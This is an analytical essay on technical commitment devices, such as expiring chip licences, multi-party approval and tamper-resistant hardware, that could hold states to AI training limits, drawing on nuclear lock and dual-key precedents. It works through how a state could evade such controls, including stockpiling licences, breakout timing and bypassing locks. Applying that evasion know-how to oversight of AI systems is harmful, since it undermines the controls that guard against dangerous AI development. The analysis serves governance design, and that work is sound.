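# Technical commitment devices that could bind states to AI restraint

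## Why states might want promises that enforce themselves

A commitment device is an arrangement that delays, penalises or prevents the breaking of a promise, so that others need not rely on the goodwill of whoever made it. Economists and arms-control scholars have studied such arrangements since the 1950s. Researchers have recently begun to design them for artificial intelligence, on the theory that governments may want to limit their AI programs but will not trust one another to respect the limits. Their designs, most of which have not been built, include computer chips that stop working when a licence runs out, computations that cannot start until several governments approve them, and data centres that no single state controls.

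Governments might want to limit AI for several reasons. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a design study for chips that could enforce agreed rules, cites the risks that terrorists will use AI to build biological or cyber weapons, that militaries will rush unreliable systems into service, and that AI systems will escape human control. It calls all of these risks speculative to some degree. But even if two governments agreed that the risks were serious and that both would be safer if both held back, they would still face a difficulty much older than AI.

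### The commitment problem

The standard account comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War harms both sides, so there should almost always be a settlement that both would have preferred. Fearon gives two reasons why states fail to reach one. The first is that leaders bluff about their strength and resolve. The second is what he called a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal that beats fighting but know that at least one of them would have reason to break it later. States have no equivalent of the courts and police that hold people to their contracts inside a country, a condition that political scientists call anarchy.

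Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers a quiet life to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone. In many repeated dealings, people cooperate because a cheat can expect retaliation next time, but here the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

He also put the reasoning into a small model. Two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 in total, and A's share is *x*. If A attacks first, it wins with probability *f*; if B attacks first, A wins with the lower probability *s*. War costs them *a* and *b* respectively. A will keep the peace only if *x* is at least *f* − *a*, and B only if *x* is at most *s* + *b*. Both conditions can hold only when *f* − *s*, the advantage of going first, is no larger than *a* + *b*, the combined cost of fighting. Suppose A wins 70% of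 the time when it strikes first and 40% when it strikes second, and war costs each side 0.1. A then needs a share of at least 0.6 to stay peaceful, while B will attack if A gets more than 0.5. No division satisfies both, even though each would be better off with an even split than with a war they started simultaneously at roughly even odds.

For AI, the equivalent of attacking first is resuming development in secret while the other side waits. The argument depends on how much a state would gain by doing this, which nobody has measured. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often remove every workable bargain. He thought it more plausible that they shrink the range of bargains and so make other causes of war worse. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which applies a similar analysis to AI, finds that a universal race is the only stable outcome under its strongest assumptions and one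 possible outcome among others under weaker ones.

A promise also has to hold when the balance of power shifts. Before 1914, German leaders feared Russia, whose army was growing stronger. Russia could in principle have promised restraint in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with Austria's, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon judges such a deal too obviously unenforceable to have been worth proposing. In his argument, one side can have a reason to renege even if neither has bad intentions and both understand each other perfectly. He adds that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, because that may remove its rival's reason to attack.

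One example of this fear came in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called on AI companies to slow down. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, as Qi (2026) reported for the Chinese newspaper Global Times in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. The same month, Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argued for "enforceable brakes" that would work without trust between the two countries, since restraint makes sense for each side only if it is confident that the other is constrained too.

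### Binding oneself

A state that cannot earn trust can try to change its own future options instead. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying that he will pay no more convinces nobody. Suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can then see that his refusal is real, because any higher price would cost him over $21,000, more than he is willing to pay. But the seller can pay the third person to release him from the bet, so the commitment holds only if whoever can cancel it refuses to.

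A promise helps the person making it only if others believe it. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges, and it is a privilege because few would lend to a company that nobody could sue. A kidnapper may want to free his prisoner, but the prisoner may have no convincing way to promise silence. Schelling suggests that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy the island's usefulness. This case is the closest to the AI proposals, which also act on the physical means of breaking the promise.

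The ability to bind oneself can also be a liability. A secret ballot stops a voter from selling his vote, but it also protects him from coercion. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises a similar worry that being able to make credible commitments about AI might help adversaries coerce the United States into making particular ones. The paper also suggests that countries acting together may have stronger mechanisms available than one country acting alone.

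### One limit, promised three ways

Suppose the United States and China agree to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and a FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic. This limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would also require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Other published proposals set the cap as high as 10^27, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of eight such schemes.

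If the ban is only a promise, each government announces it and tells its companies to comply, but neither can see inside the other's data centres. Something close to this happened on 20 November 2026, when Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's own record of their meeting adds little detail. Domestic rules have also depended on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the computation thresholds in European and American regulation relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check.

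Verification lets states check whether others are keeping to the ban. Inspectors count chips, measure power use and rerun samples of declared computations to see whether the records are true. But verification doesn't make the ban harder to break. A government that wants a run of 10^25 FLOP can still start one tonight, and is held back by the expectation that others will notice and respond. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that leaders might be unwilling to punish a breach, although it argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own programs would probably be worried enough to follow through. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the design study by Petrie and colleagues, grants that an agreement based on verification may at first look less stable than one with enforcement, because a state could defect suddenly.

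A self-enforcing ban builds the limit into the hardware. Each AI chip (a data-centre processor specialised for AI work) might sit beside a second processor that counts the operations in a run and blocks any step that would take the total past 10^24. Alternatively, the chips might need a permit for any large run, which both governments might have to approve. A government that changed its mind would then have to defeat or replace the hardware rather than just give an order. Petrie and colleagues also describe an intermediate form, in which each state locks its own chips to a rule for a fixed period and cannot undo the lock early. If states undertake to renew these locks well before they expire, a missed renewal gives the others some warning.

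Chip locks would make an agreement only partly self-enforcing. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a country that can make advanced chips can make new ones without locks, and so leave the agreement gradually. They also allow that locks may be unnecessary if the main states trust each other enough to accept simpler checks. Most published proposals still rely on inspection. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven would require on-site inspectors, four an authority's approval before training, four kill switches and three chip licences.

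### Why proposals fasten on compute

The ban in the example limits computation, as do nearly all the proposed devices, because the inputs to an AI model differ in how easily they can be controlled. Those inputs are data, algorithms, skilled people, and compute, which is the processing power used to train and run the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares them as targets for control. Data and algorithms are information, so once they are public, anyone can easily copy them, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A finished model can be copied just as easily, because it consists of weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

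Chips are physical objects that owners can keep others from using and inspectors can count, and their speeds are documented. Large training runs often need thousands of chips working together in buildings with conspicuous power and cooling equipment, although a determined builder might hide such a building underground or inside another industrial plant. Only a few firms can make the most advanced chips. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, so rules for them could leave most other computing alone.

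Controls on compute work better against training a model than against running one. Training adjusts the model's weights using an enormous number of examples, and for a leading model it takes a vast amount of computation in a single project. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means computing an answer to a question. Each answer takes far less computation than training, though Sastry and colleagues note that billions of them add up to the larger share of all AI computing. A single copy can run on so few chips that outsiders would struggle to find it. A limit on training can therefore prevent a more powerful model from being built, but it does little about an existing model whose weights have leaked.

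FLOP limits are also crude, because the amount of computation is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms get more out of the same amount, so a fixed limit grows looser over time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the amount of computation needed for a dangerous model shrank, controls on registered chips would keep working but cost more. The search for hidden facilities would fail first, because a small data centre looks much like any other building.

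### Digital signatures and tamper resistance

Most of the chip-based devices depend on digital signatures. A signer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a code that nobody can feasibly produce without that key. Anyone with the public key can check that the code belongs to the message, and the check fails if even one digit of the message changes. A chip that contains a government's public key can therefore distinguish a genuine permit from a forged one, even without a network connection. Designers can also require signatures from, say, any three of five governments, a rule known as k-of-n approval. The check shows which key signed the permit, but not whether the signer acted honestly or whether the key was stolen.

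None of this helps if the chip's owner can bypass the check, or can extract the chip's private key and use it to sign false reports. The second ingredient is therefore tamper resistance. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the AI chip sits in a sealed casing with sensors. When the sensors detect an intrusion, the electronics erase the secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently ruin the chip. It is not yet clear whether such a casing could withstand a government with a well-equipped laboratory. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against such attackers among the open challenges, and Petrie and colleagues think that a very high standard of physical security could take several years to achieve.

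### Four questions to ask of any device

*Who can trigger it?* In the running example, one government, a group of governments voting by signature, or the owner of the chips could hold the keys that allow or refuse a large run. Petrie and colleagues warn that whoever sets the rules for such chips gains great power over their use at very little cost. Schelling's example of the house buyer raises the related question of who can release a state from its commitment, and in return for what.

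A device can be designed to run until it receives an order to stop, or to run only while it has permission that must be renewed. A chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can block a stop order, so Petrie and colleagues regard permission that expires as the only reliable form of remote off-switch. With this design, however, chips also stop if renewal is merely late. Designers can limit the disruption with a baseline ruleset, a restricted set of computations that always remain available.

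A state that hosts a data centre controls the building, the power supply and the guards. It can cut communications, expel foreign staff and take its time dismantling the chips. An arrangement that binds a company may therefore not bind the government of the country where the machines are.

A breakout runs from the decision to break the agreement to an advantage that others can no longer counter. Crossing the limit is quick. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what a well-run cluster gets from an Nvidia H100, then 1,000 chips without working locks reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and 10,000 reach it in three days. Obtaining that many unlocked chips and turning the resulting model into a lead take longer. The total time matters relative to how long rivals need to notice and respond.

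The time a cheater needs to catch up may shrink even while every state complies. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country that has paused and a follower six months behind it. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up. Two years later it needs 5.74 months, because its stock of computing power has kept growing while the frontier has not advanced. With the monitoring costs that Gan assumes, the agreement remains worth keeping for both sides until month 18.9, and halving those costs extends this to month 31.8. These figures come from an invented scenario and would change with its assumptions. In such a case, a lock that took six months to defeat would give the leader up to six more months to react, if the leader learned of the attempt as soon as it began.

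## Nuclear weapon locks and NATO's dual-key arrangements

The United States has fitted coded locks to nuclear weapons since the early 1960s. These locks, called permissive action links (PALs), keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Like the proposed AI devices, they act on the machine itself. Sastry and colleagues cite them as a precedent for putting dangerous training runs under the control of several parties. But the United States designed PALs to prevent unauthorized use of its own weapons, which is a different task from making a state keep a promise to its rivals.

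### Why the United States locked its own weapons

In the 1950s the United States feared a Soviet armoured invasion of Western Europe but could not, for political reasons, keep an army there large enough to stop one. It instead spread nuclear weapons, including missiles, artillery shells and land mines, among its NATO allies, as the computer-security researcher Steven Bellovin recounts in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004). American law let only the president authorise their use, but the physical safeguards were weak. Around 1960, American inspectors at a German airfield found an aircraft carrying live nuclear bombs with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot to stop an unauthorised take-off, but Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist in the inspection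 party, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

President John F. Kennedy wondered whether control of the nuclear weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, a research library in Washington. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the European allies until there were plans to lock them. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for American as well as allied units (*National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*).

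A memo attached to the order, from Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner, listed four things a lock might do, in rising order of difficulty: stop a single deranged person; satisfy the legal and political requirement that the United States stay in control; keep American or allied troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis or battle; and make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force. Wiesner thought that existing safeguards met the first aim in part. The available hardware could not fully meet the last, which would require weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock. This last aim matters most for AI agreements, where the party trying to defeat the lock may be a government with the device in its own laboratory.

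Wiesner offered five programmes. The narrowest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the widest, which also covered weapons based in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters, at a cost of about $23 million. Wiesner expected installation to finish in August 1964.

Bellovin reports that senior officers resented the suggestion that the military could not be trusted and feared that locks would make the weapons less reliable. They came to accept the locks because they could place locked weapons nearer the front without much risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. As in Schelling's point about a corporation's right to be sued, accepting a constraint gave the officers a freedom that they would otherwise have lacked.

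### How the locks work

The equipment of 1962 was simple. Bombs and longer-range missiles got an electromechanical switch that needed a preset number. Some other weapons got a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, and troops kept the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents.

A short code alone gives little protection. Someone who could try a four-digit code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 possibilities in about 28 hours. Later locks therefore limit the number of attempts. If a weapon with a six-digit code disabled itself after ten wrong tries, a thief would have a one in 100,000 chance of guessing the code. Recent American locks use codes of six or 12 digits, and Bellovin says that too many wrong entries disable the weapon until the factory rebuilds it. Different codes can arm different groups of weapons, run a test or change the codes.

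Instead of guessing the code, a thief can try to wire around the lock. The exact designs are secret, but Bellovin infers from the open literature that designers find the one path every detonation must take and block it. That path is most likely the high-voltage supply to the detonators. Designers bury the lock's switch deep in the weapon, and in newer types they surround it with a protective skin. Breaking the skin ruins the weapon without setting off a nuclear explosion. Bellovin judges that a thief could have bypassed the early locks with difficulty, but that the newest type appears impossible to bypass.

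A permissive action link (PAL) checks only whether the code is correct, not whether the order to use the weapon is wise. It does not bind the president, who can release the codes and change who holds them. The card that an American president carries holds codes that prove his identity to the military, while the codes that unlock the weapons are stored in encrypted form at air bases. In Wiesner's memo, officers at any level of command could hold the unlocking codes. In an emergency, the government could even give them to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would restore the earlier readiness and weak control.

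American missile crews at home later showed that an owner can weaken its own lock. By Bellovin's account, the launch code for the country's land-based missiles was 00000000 for years, though the Air Force has denied ever using such a code to enable a missile. He explains in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that the story concerns "use control systems", which block a launch, rather than PALs, which sit in the weapon. In *When your security is too secure* (2025), he adds that real codes came into use after Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, took the matter to Congress.

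The older safeguard, which required two officers to turn two keys several metres apart within a few seconds of each other, was no stronger. Bellovin has read that launch officers repeatedly discovered that one person could turn both keys by fastening a spoon to one key and tying a string to the spoon.

The locks spread slowly, even in Europe. The US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the lock programme top priority. Yet in 1974 some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks, and in 1981 half the locks in service were mechanical combination locks.

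### Two governments, two keys

A PAL lets one government stop everyone else from using its weapons, while dual-key custody lets each of two governments stop the other from using the weapons they share. The best-documented example of dual-key custody is Thor, an American ballistic missile with a range of about 1,500 miles. Britain deployed 60 Thors at 20 sites between 1958 and 1963, according to the heritage agency Historic England.

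Under the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1958), Britain would own the missiles and provide the crews, the United States would keep ownership and custody of the warheads, and any launch would need a joint decision. Duncan Sandys, the defence minister, assured Parliament that governments, not military commanders, would make this "joint positive decision" (Hansard, 1958). Opposition members were doubtful, and one suggested that Britain was supplying labour and money for purposes that only the Americans could decide.

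The planners first meant to store the warheads away from the missiles, which would have given the Americans firm physical control but made launches slow to prepare. Twigge and Scott (2000) report in *The Other Other Missiles of October* that readying a missile would have taken 57 hours if its warhead was at Lakenheath, a base in Suffolk, 24 hours if it was at one of the main missile bases, and 15 minutes if it was already fitted. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the authorities decided to fit the warheads permanently.

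From then on, American custody depended largely on a key. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead. An adviser warned Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, that this stretched the meaning of custody. If holding one of the two firing keys amounted to exclusive control, the ally holding the other could claim exclusive control too.

The mechanism also had faults. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway. Another officer recalled that finding ways around the dual keys was "a game we all played", although Twigge and Scott think the crews did this to expose weaknesses rather than exploit them. The Thors never received PALs, and only one American took part in each launch. Twigge and Scott conclude that a British crew could perhaps have armed a missile without American consent, while it is almost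 inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British. Although the two governments had equal vetoes on paper, Britain's was stronger in practice because it had more people at the site.

Unlike a PAL, this arrangement did bind the American president, who could not fire a Thor without Britain's consent. But it covered only those 60 missiles, and he had many others elsewhere. After five years, either government could also withdraw with six months' notice.

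Even with dual keys, Kennedy and his advisers worried during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 that someone would fire the Jupiter missiles in Turkey without permission. The missiles did not yet have the new locks. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles if necessary to prevent an unauthorised launch.

### Ukraine: the weapons without the codes

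The Thor agreement bound two allies who had chosen it. The breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 was a harsher test of divided control, because it left Ukraine with the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. Ukraine had physical possession of the weapons, but Moscow had the codes and the command system through which a launch order would have to pass.

The United States offered the Soviet Union its lock technology in 1971. The Soviets declined, preferring what Bellovin quotes as "people watching people who watched still other people". The army, the KGB and a political officer shared control of the weapons. The Soviets also came to use coded locks of their own. After 1991 these had an advantage over human guards, because officers stationed in Ukraine could transfer their loyalty to the new state but would still lack a code that only Moscow knew.

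A commonly cited estimate is that Ukraine would have needed 12 to 18 months to gain full operational control of the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Factories in Ukraine had built some of the missiles, so it was better placed to do this than most countries would have been. The estimate was never tested, because Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the weapons and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996. No one can say how much the locks contributed to Ukraine's decision, since Washington and Moscow both pressed it to disarm and it received compensation and security assurances in return.

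Even so, a delay of that length would be valuable in an AI agreement. Added to the catch-up times in Gan's scenario, it would at least double the time rivals had to respond, provided they noticed when the work began. The Ukrainian case is some evidence that a lock can delay a capable state for a useful period, but not that it would hold indefinitely.

### Pakistan: the fear of a hidden switch

Pakistan's problem was closer to the one PALs were designed to solve. After the September 2001 attacks, American officials feared that terrorists or disloyal insiders might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. A good lock would have served Pakistan's interests as much as America's, and the two governments discussed American help.

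Pakistani officials worried that the technology might contain a hidden "kill switch" with which the United States could disable their arsenal, and U.S. government lawyers concluded that the Non-Proliferation Treaty ruled out sharing the locks. The New York Times revealed in November 2007 that Washington had instead spent about $100 million on other help, including helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training. American officials believed that Pakistan had developed a lock of its own.

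That autumn Tim Dierks, a member of a cryptography mailing list, proposed publishing an open lock design that any nuclear state could build for itself. He reasoned that even if the United States were willing to share its technology, the recipient "may not really trust the source". Bellovin replied in *Open-source PAL* (2007) that he did not think the idea would be fruitful.

France had found another way around the problem in the 1970s. French scientists described their work on locks to American colleagues, who told them when they were on the wrong track, so France benefited from American experience without installing an American device. Suppliers can be suspicious too. When China asked for help with locks in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it thought the answer would reveal too much about American warheads.

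Pakistan's objection is more serious for AI chips. Pakistan feared that a device meant to protect its weapons might secretly let a foreign government disable them, whereas the stated purpose of many of the AI proposals is to let others disable or restrict the chips. A government considering such a chip would have to be sure that the lock did only what the agreement said, and Chinese officials have already voiced similar suspicions about chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer.

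### From warheads to chips

Sastry and colleagues suggest that large training runs could require approval from several parties, such as regulators, independent auditors or an international body. They call the idea speculative and think that only extreme risks might justify it. They cite PALs as a precedent because these locks "require multiple authorized individuals", which lowers the risk of error or malice and makes people more accountable for the decision. They also warn that each party with a veto would gain great power and might use it to block useful work.

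The precedent is weaker than this suggests. Some PALs split a code between two people, but both answered to the same government, and the 1962 order allowed a single American officer to hold the whole code. PALs show that a government can use codes to control distant machines. The Thor keys are the better precedent for control shared between governments, though they worked between close allies.

Nuclear weapons are also easier to lock than AI chips. A weapon is meant to stay unused, so its lock can block it all the time without causing inconvenience. AI chips are meant to run constantly, and the arithmetic in a forbidden training run is much the same as in a permitted one, so a chip lock has to distinguish the two or rely on someone who can. Whoever votes on a training run must know enough about it to judge, and some of those details may be commercially sensitive, as Sastry and colleagues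 point out, whereas the holder of a PAL code needs no such information.

AI chips also far outnumber nuclear weapons. The United States had roughly 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe at the peak in the early 1970s, whereas chipmakers now sell millions of AI chips a year. In 1962, Wiesner recommended building an electronic lock into all future weapons so that the option of using it would always be available. That advice still looks sound, because fitting locks to existing weapons took decades. Chipmakers could build locks into new chips, but this would not help with those already sold.

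A single failure is less dangerous with chips than with warheads, because one stolen warhead could destroy a city, while one unlocked chip is of almost no use for training a leading model. But if a state defeated the locks on 1% of a million chips, it would have 10,000 chips, enough to pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days if it could run them together. The risk depends largely on whether each chip takes weeks of laboratory work to unlock or whether a method discovered once works on all of them with little extra effort.

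Nuclear locks also had the advantage that American troops guarded the locked weapons in Europe, so a thief would have had to defeat the lock before reinforcements arrived. AI chips would mostly be in data centres inside the state they were meant to restrain, where its engineers could work on them undisturbed. This is closer to Ukraine's position in 1991, except that a large AI power would have more money and better semiconductor laboratories than Ukraine did.

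The hardest difference to overcome is political. America's NATO allies accepted its locks because they relied on it for protection and would otherwise have had no American weapons. Ukraine inherited its locks and never agreed to them. Pakistan, a partner of the United States at the time, was wary of an American lock even for its own protection. No major power in these cases knowingly let a rival lock weapons it had built and paid for, which is what the more ambitious AI proposals would require of the United States and China.

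## Chip licences that expire

Unlike the lock on a warhead, a lock on an AI chip would normally be open. It would close after a set period unless the owner had obtained a new code. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a study by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Washington think tank CNAS, calls this code an operating licence. They propose that every data-centre AI chip have a security module that checks for a current licence and blocks the chip if the licence has lapsed. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. They compare this to the product keys that unlock commercial software, and they intended it first for American export controls and later for international agreements.

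Petrie (2024) worked out the simplest version in detail in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. It would change only a chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip and controls its basic functions, so it could be used on chips that customers already own. It is called offline licensing because the chip needs no live connection to the licence issuer. An owner could email the regulator a list of chip numbers, then load the licences it received onto machines with no internet access.

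### From licence to halt

Each chip needs an identity that its owner cannot change. Otherwise an owner could obtain one licence and use it on thousands of chips.

The licence is a small file that gives the identity of the chip it is for, a serial number and the amount of use it allows. Petrie's example allows 10^15 clock cycles, a cycle being one tick of the chip's internal clock. The regulator signs the file with its private key. When the chip starts up, it checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is in the chip's firmware. It also checks that the licence is for that chip and that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before. It then records the serial number, adds the cycles to a meter and begins work.

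The meter counts down clock cycles as the chip runs. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time, which is simple to write rules about. They don't measure what the chip is doing, so a cycle spent on a forbidden training run counts the same as any other. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another stored licence. If there is none, it displays an error message and stays halted until one arrives. Switching the chip off forfeits any cycles left on the meter.

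To prevent an owner from reusing an old licence, the chip has to store the last serial number in memory that survives a loss of power and that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggests using tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and notes that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them to spare. If each licence used up one fuse, 100 fuses would last more than eight years with 30-day licences but only 100 days with daily ones. Very short licences therefore need a different method, in which the chip generates a random number each time and the regulator signs a reply that is valid only for that number.

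Old firmware is a similar problem, since it contains no licence check. Many chips already have a counter that only goes up and records the oldest firmware version they will accept. They also will not start with firmware the manufacturer has not signed. But one faulty release can undo this protection, because an owner who never installs the corrected version can exploit the fault for as long as the chip lasts.

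### Why expiry works when a stop order does not

Petrie and colleagues considered expiry the only reliable remote off-switch because an owner can block an order to shut down. Petrie (2025) adds in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that the chips might be offline, in a shielded building whose location the issuer does not know. With a licence, the issuer shuts the chips down by letting it expire, so there is no message to block. To keep them running, the owner needs a new valid signature, which is impossible to produce without the issuer's private key.

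An owner who cannot forge a renewal can still try to delay needing one, most easily by stockpiling licences, which requires no tampering. A state planning to break an agreement could request licences at the usual rate, run its chips less than it claimed, and build up several months' supply beforehand. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences only after receiving a signed report from each chip showing that it has used its earlier ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest giving chips a clock that keeps the actual date, so that a licence expires on a fixed day whether or not the owner has used it. Designers would then have to prevent owners from slowing the clock.

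Expiry also does not affect what the chips have already produced. If a state finishes training a model before its licences run out, it can copy the weights to any unlocked chips it has and run the model there.

### How much computing is left after a refusal

A renewed licence keeps working for its full term, whatever the issuer learns the next day. If a state renews 30-day licences for 100,000 chips and breaks the agreement the same day, it can still use all the chips for 30 days, even if the issuer refuses any further renewals.

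This calculation again assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is 40% of 10^15, roughly the rated speed of an Nvidia H100 for the arithmetic used in training. The whole fleet then delivers 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second. Over thirty days (2.592 million seconds), the state could still use about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 104 times the 10^24 limit in the running example, and the fleet would pass that limit in just under seven hours.

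| Time left on every licence | Most FLOP the fleet can still use | Multiple of the 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.04 × 10^26 | 104 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 | 24 |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 |
| 6 hours | 8.6 × 10^23 | 0.86 |

These figures are worst cases for a state with no spare licences. If the chips renewed on staggered dates, the average chip would have 15 days left on a 30-day licence, and the total would fall by half. A state that had saved one spare licence for each chip would have twice the original total.

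Only the six-hour licence keeps the fleet of 100,000 chips below 10^24, and it is too short to be dependable. Computers could easily handle the 400,000 signed renewals it would require each day, but a network failure lasting one morning could stop every chip. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection or carry the licences in by hand.

A higher cap makes the problem much easier. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the published proposals mentioned earlier, the same fleet would need 289 days to reach the cap, and a 30-day licence would allow about a tenth of the computing it needed. But a fleet of a million chips could exceed even that cap before a 30-day licence expired. The length of the licence would therefore have to depend on both the cap and the size of the fleet, and get shorter as the fleet grew.

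Licences can also expire after a set amount of use instead of a set time. At an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second, Petrie's example of 10^15 cycles would last 6.8 days and allow the fleet about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Because the meter counts cycles rather than arithmetic, a state that raised its utilisation from 40% to 60% would get 50% more computation from the same licence. A quota counted in operations would prevent this. If each chip were licensed for 10^19 operations, the fleet could do at most 10^24 in total, however fast it ran.

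This is hardly an improvement for a busy fleet, whose ordinary work would use up such a quota in about seven hours. Quotas are more useful for chips that normally do little. If a fleet's usual work took a quarter of the computing assumed here, a month's quota would be 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the state could not exceed it by suddenly running the chips at full capacity. But a state could save a quota with no end date for later, so a careful design would probably include both a quota and an end date.

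An expired licence could slow a chip down instead of stopping it completely. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, RAND, an American research organisation, described a scheme in 2024 in which chips without a current licence fall back to 1% of their normal performance. This would make a smuggled chip useless for most purposes. But 100,000 chips at 1% do as much work as 1,000 chips at full speed, which is enough to pass 10^24 FLOP within a month if they can still run together. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips without a licence could be restricted to small clusters, with too little external bandwidth for anyone to combine the clusters. That would prevent large unlicensed training runs better than slowing each chip down.

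### What companies already sell

Nvidia already enforces expiring licences on some of its software. Its guide for business customers, *Licensing*, covers virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical chip. A virtual machine that starts without a licence runs at full capability for 20 minutes, then its computing performance drops to an idle level until it obtains one. A licensed machine that loses contact with the licence server also slows down after a grace period. An older version of the product applied the penalty in stages, at 20 minutes and at 24 hours. These checks are in software, and they work mostly because the customers are businesses with contracts and reputations to protect.

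Intel tried a similar way of selling hardware, called Intel On Demand. It built extra features into its Xeon server processors and charged customers to activate them. RAND's researchers cited the product as a commercial precedent for licensing AI chips, but Intel now appears to have dropped it. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the company archived the supporting code in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. Customers had objected to paying again for circuits already in processors they had bought, but there is no sign that the locks themselves failed. The complaints suggest that buyers will resist licensing unless they get something in return, such as access to chips that export rules would otherwise deny them.

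Many of the parts needed for a stronger system already exist. Petrie inferred from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 has the most important security features, although it was unclear how much spare protected memory it had. In April 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months, and that licensing could be in use within a year. CNAS estimated that hardware able to withstand determined attackers would take between 18 months and four years.

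Two years after Petrie's estimate, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that licensing built on existing commercial security still needed engineering work but no fundamental research. Licensing that could resist a government in possession of the chips and off-switches built into the hardware are both technically plausible, but neither has a working prototype. Once developed, such chips would take about another four years to become common enough. O'Gara and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote RAND's study, list open problems that are quite basic: which quantities a chip should meter, whether existing start-up checks can resist tampering, and how to authenticate licences across hundreds of thousands of chips.

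### When the owner is the attacker

Most computer security protects the owner of a machine from outsiders. A licence has to protect part of the machine from its owner.

How secure licences need to be depends on their purpose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which recommends licensing as a way for governments to discourage chip smuggling, accepts that it will not be perfectly secure. The aim is to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. Disabling 90% of them would be a great success for that purpose, but in an agreement between major powers, the remaining 10% could be decisive.

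CNAS distinguishes three kinds of attacker. The first will spend little and wants to avoid discovery, the second will spend heavily but still wants to hide, and the third, the most dangerous, will spend heavily and doesn't care who knows. A state preparing to break an agreement would probably behave like the second kind until its licence renewals stopped, and like the third afterwards. Seals that reveal tampering are useful during the preparation, when inspectors can still visit and discovery would harm the state. Once the breach is public, the chips themselves have to resist attack for as long as the other states need to respond.

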